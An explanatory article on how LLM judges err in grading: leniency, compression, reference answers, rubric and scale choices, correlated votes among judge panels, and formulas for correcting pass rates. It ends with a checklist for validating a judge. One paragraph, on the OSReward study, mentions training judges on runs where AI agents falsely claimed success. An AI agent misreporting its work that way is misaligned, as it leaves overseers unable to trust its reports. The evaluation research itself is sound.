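References sharply raised balanced accuracy on the factual questions in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, but they made the judge much worse at assessing summaries. With the source article alone, the judge caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. Adding a reference summary raised this to 93.1 per cent, but it also raised the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged from 31 to 70 per cent. J fell from 0.53 to 0.23, so the judge became stricter but much less able to tell errors from correct sentences.

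Judges who have a reference can also miss faults that it doesn't cover. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges with references accepted all 300 sound claims, but also 42 of 300 claims to which the researchers had added contradictions. The added text didn't conflict with anything in the reference, and a panel without references rejected many of those 42.

A wrong reference can do more harm than none. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that AI agents fill in when they call another program, such as a date or an account number. The researchers derived a reference for each value from the full history of the agent's task. These references helped all four judges on every test set. When the researchers replaced the right value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else, the judges' acceptance rate on two of the three test sets fell by 15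 to 57 percentage points for right values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones. Anyone who adds references to reduce leniency should check them first, and list every acceptable answer where there are several.

### Detailed prompts and separate criteria

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared a minimal prompt with a long one that added classification rules, a step-by-step procedure and examples. The judges had the correct answer in both cases. The long prompt lowered the study's "leniency rate", but that is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, so it can fall simply because wrong rejections become more common. The published results imply these counts for about 12,000 verdicts with each prompt:

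| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | About 330 | About 76 | 96.6% |
| Long and detailed | About 249 | About 226 | 96.0% |

With the long prompt, the judges caught 81 more wrong answers and rejected 150 more right ones. That could be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does a lot of harm, but the judges didn't become more accurate. The labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the shift from wrong acceptances to wrong rejections.

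Switching models changed leniency more than rewriting the prompt did. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference might explain some of that. Giving the judges more time to reason made almost no difference.

Many guides recommend scoring one criterion at a time, so that a good impression on one doesn't raise the score on the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with three inexpensive LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated work. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, the judges scored below the human raters whether they read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Sending a separate request for each criterion cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as sending the whole rubric at once. Because these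 judges were mostly too harsh, the study can't show whether separating the criteria would make a lenient judge stricter.

More rubric detail can also make a harsh judge harsher. Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B either the names of the criteria or the full rubric. When the model gave each essay one overall score, the full rubric moved the offset from −0.39 to −0.05 and improved agreement with the human raters. When the model scored six criteria at once, the full rubric moved the offset from −0.66 to −0.83 and worsened agreement.

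### Changing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation*, which falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

| Scale | Agreement between human and LLM averages | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
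|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale did best, but only by about one per cent of the scale. The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the LLMs became less lenient. The students also agreed with each other most on the 0-to-5 scale, so more consistent human scores may account for part of the gain. On MT-Bench's open-ended questions, the 0-to-10 scale did best.

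*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found a small advantage for finer scales. When judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, their average bias was 0.08 points on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.15 points on coarser scales, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Much of the difference came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. Neither study set a pass mark, so the effect on wrongly rejected work is unknown. Changing the number of points on the scale seems unlikely to fix a judge that is far too generous.

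Scored examples for each level look more useful, particularly against compression. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). With only a written rubric, it gave the right score to 22 per cent of the best drawings and 35 per cent of the worst. Adding five examples for each score raised these figures to 52 and 41 per cent and reduced the average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The examples made GPT-5 more accurate at both ends of the scale rather than simply stricter, but it still overrated nearly 60 per cent of the worst drawings.

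### Telling the judge to be harsh

Judges readily follow instructions about strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models labelled items as safe or unsafe under a strict rubric and then a looser one. The looser wording changed the verdict on 32 to 70.5 per cent of items, and at least 99 per cent of those changes were from unsafe to safe. Even among items the researchers considered clear-cut, 30 to 68 per cent of verdicts changed. This suggests such instructions mainly move the judge's cut-off.

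Overton is more optimistic in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-OSS 120B scored four models' explanations on nine criteria. Adding "harsh but fair" to the prompt lowered the average score by 0.15 to 0.25 points out of 5 and widened the spread of scores. Overton interprets the wider spread as the judge making finer distinctions, but it could equally be noise, since there were no human scores to compare against. The original prompt already called for "very critical" evaluations, and relevance scores stayed at or near 5.00 after the change.

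Stricter judges can also reject right answers, which shows up when experts or an answer key have settled which answers are right. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) made judges stricter by raising the cut-off for acceptance, which was the probability a judge assigned to an answer being correct. Reducing acceptance to 35 per cent took cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998, so the judge considered most of the answers it rejected probably correct. Of the right answers rejected at these cut-offs, 81 per cent of those from one model and 67 per cent of those from another were to questions that the judge could answer correctly itself.

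Training may reduce leniency more than instructions do. *OSReward* describes two small judges trained on about 100,000 judgements of agents' work. A second stage of training focused on runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. The judges were nearly as accurate as the most reliable commercial ones, at between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the cost, and the reduction in leniency carried over to other test sets.

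### Why majority voting fails

Majority voting works well when each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges make different mistakes. Lenient judges often meet neither condition when the work is bad.

Suppose 14 judges each independently reject 25 per cent of invalid comments, and the panel rejects a comment if at least seven of them object. The panel would then reject only about 4 per cent of invalid comments, so it would be far more lenient than its members.

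Accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

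The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

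Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the pairs. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in a different panel, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

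Taking several votes from the same judge helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a small Qwen model was 46.3 per cent accurate with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five.

Averaging scores can still remove errors in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, averaging three models cut the average deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. If every model is lenient, the average will be lenient too.

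### Letting a minority veto

Jain and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a rule that rejects a comment on a student's code if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The table compares this rule with other ways of using the same judges.

| Rule | Invalid comments rejected (TNR) | Valid comments accepted (TPR) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single judge | 25% | 96% | 0.21 |
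| Majority vote | 19.2% | – | – |
| Four-vote veto | 30.9% | 95.5% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 83.8% | 0.37 |

The veto works better than the majority vote but still misses more than two-thirds of the invalid comments. Fourteen independent judges with the typical rates would do much better under the same rule, rejecting about 48 per cent of invalid comments and only 0.2 per cent of valid ones. Shared errors explain much of this gap. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule can catch them. Letting any one judge veto a comment would catch most of the rest, but it could reject up to 42 per cent of the valid comments.

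Of 1,000 comments, 925 of them valid, the four-vote veto would reject about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones. Gemini alone separates valid from invalid comments better than the 14-judge veto, at a fraction of the cost, but it rejects more valid comments. The choice depends on whether rejecting valid comments or accepting invalid ones does more harm.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid, and the veto did this well, with a largest error of 2.8 points. This is partly because, when 92.5 per cent of comments are valid, the number of valid comments it rejects nearly equals the number of invalid ones it passes. If only half were valid, it would pass 82 per cent of comments at the same error rates. Jain and colleagues also used human labels to set the threshold at four, so the veto still depends on expert marking.

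### Correcting a pass rate

If someone knows a judge's TPR and TNR, they can rearrange the formula for the apparent pass rate to recover the true share of good work, *g*:

g = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 passes 85.5 per cent of the work:

g = (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105 ÷ 0.21 = 0.50

Half of the work is good. But dividing by 0.21 also makes any chance error in the observed pass rate nearly five times as large. With 1,000 pieces of work, the observed 85.5 per cent is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way, and the corrected 50 per cent by about 10.4. Experts could get the same precision by marking 89 randomly chosen pieces.

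Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the two rates are also estimates. An honest interval for the corrected score has to include the uncertainty from the expert-marked sample as well as from the work that the judge graded. A common approximation shows how they combine:

standard error of g ≈ √(A + B + C) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

A = observed pass rate × (1 − observed pass rate) ÷ pieces judged

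B = g² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ good pieces marked by experts

C = (1 − g)² × TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ bad pieces marked by experts

The 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The table applies this to 1,000 judged pieces, half of them good:

| How the estimate is made | Judge with TPR 0.96 and TNR 0.25 | Judge with TPR and TNR of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with the two rates known exactly | ±10.4 points | ±3.9 points |
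| Correction with rates from 100 good and 100 bad pieces | ±24.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| No judge; experts mark 200 random pieces | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |

With the lenient judge, the corrected score is so uncertain that it is better to use the experts' marks alone. Even with the much better judge, the corrected score is barely better than those marks. Lee and colleagues tested real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. No judge was accurate enough to make corrected scores more precise than the same number of human labels alone, though stronger judges came closer.

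The correction is more worthwhile when the same expert-marked sample can be used for many later tests. Lee and colleagues also choose how many good and bad pieces the experts should mark so that the interval is as narrow as possible. For the lenient judge above, C is about five times B, so extra marking should go mainly to bad work.

### Estimating many judges together

Jain and colleagues' regression applies the pass-rate formula to all their models at once. Pairing 14 writers with 14 judges gave 196 observed pass rates. The regression estimates the 14 shares of valid comments and 28 judge error rates that best fit those pass rates while staying close to the human labels where they exist.

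Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, because it can't separate a judge's generosity from the quality of the comments. Labelling one model's comments reduced the error to that of the best voting rule. Labelling five models' comments reduced it to 1.2 points and took about 200 hours of work.

The 1.2-point figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. Human labels existed for only six models, so each test used five and held out the sixth. The published figure is the average error across those tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 points was its worst error across six models. The models were also so similar that predicting each one's share of valid comments from the average of the other five, without any judge, would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average.

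### Correcting an average score

The simplest way to correct scores is to subtract the offset, the average gap between the model's scores and human ones. Kucia and colleagues measured how many human-marked essays it takes to detect an offset. They started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95 per cent interval for the average gap excluded zero. The median combination of model, prompt and criterion needed five essays in two of their three collections and ten in the third. The most needed was 1,460, for an offset of about −0.05 points, and in two of 200 cases even the full dataset wasn't enough.

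Most of these offsets were harsh, but the same arithmetic applies to lenient ones. A few essays are enough to notice a large offset, but measuring it precisely takes more. If the gaps between judge and expert have a standard deviation of one point, it takes 100 essays to measure the offset to within about 0.2 points. Checking again after every five essays also makes a false alarm more likely.

### When corrections fail

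Both corrections assume that the judge makes the same errors on new work as on the expert-marked sample. The pass-rate formula still works if the share of good work changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but not if the judge's error rates change. Take Zhou and colleagues' judge, whose TNR was 0.68 on a weak model's answers and 0.17 on a stronger model's. Suppose that it accepts 90 per cent of right answers from both, and that 80 per cent of the stronger model's answers are right. It would pass 88.6 per cent of them. Correcting this with the TNR measured on the weaker model gives:

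g = (0.886 + 0.68 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.68 − 1) = 97.6 per cent

The correction doubles the error, from about 9 points to 18. The corrected result looks plausible, so it gives no sign that something has changed, as a result above 100 per cent would. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for groups of answers that the judge treats differently, such as short and long ones. That helps only if someone knows which groups matter and has enough marked work in each.

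Subtracting an offset from every score can't undo compression. Stretching the scores restores the gaps between them but also magnifies the noise. With the slope of 0.27 in Corsi and colleagues' psychology assignments, one mark of random variation would become 3.7 marks. No formula can recover differences missing from the scores, as when Llama 4 Scout gave almost every conference paper an 8.

### Withholding scores

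A model can't inflate scores if it reviews work without scoring it. The AAAI-26 pilot used AI reviews this way and left the scores and recommendations to people. This approach makes most sense for a model that finds faults well but gives them too little weight, as GPT-5 did in Fichtl and colleagues' test.

When the model gives no score, someone still has to read the critique and decide, so withholding scores can't help where the purpose is to grade thousands of answers automatically. A critique without a score can still be lenient. The pilot did not test whether people made stricter decisions when the AI review had no score.

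### Checking a judge before use

1. Collect work from the same source that the judge will grade, such as the same model or the same year group. Include enough bad work: with 50 bad pieces, the TNR can be uncertain by up to 14 points either way, and with 100 by up to 10.
2. Have two experts mark it independently without seeing the judge's verdicts. The gap between them shows how much disagreement is normal.
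3. Run the judge with the exact model, prompt, scale and reference answers planned for real use. Yang and colleagues recommend recording how many replies the software couldn't read and what it did with them, and swapping the order of the answers if the judge compares pairs.
4. For verdicts, calculate the TPR and TNR separately. For scores, calculate the offset and check the weakest and strongest work for compression, using one expert's marks to sort the work and the other's for the comparison.
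5. If the judge misses many faults, try a checked reference answer, scored examples or a different model, and count the good work that each change wrongly rejects. If it separates good work from bad but its totals are off, correct the totals and report the full interval.
6. Test the final version on marked work that played no part in choosing it. Repeat the check whenever the judge, the prompt or the source of the work changes.
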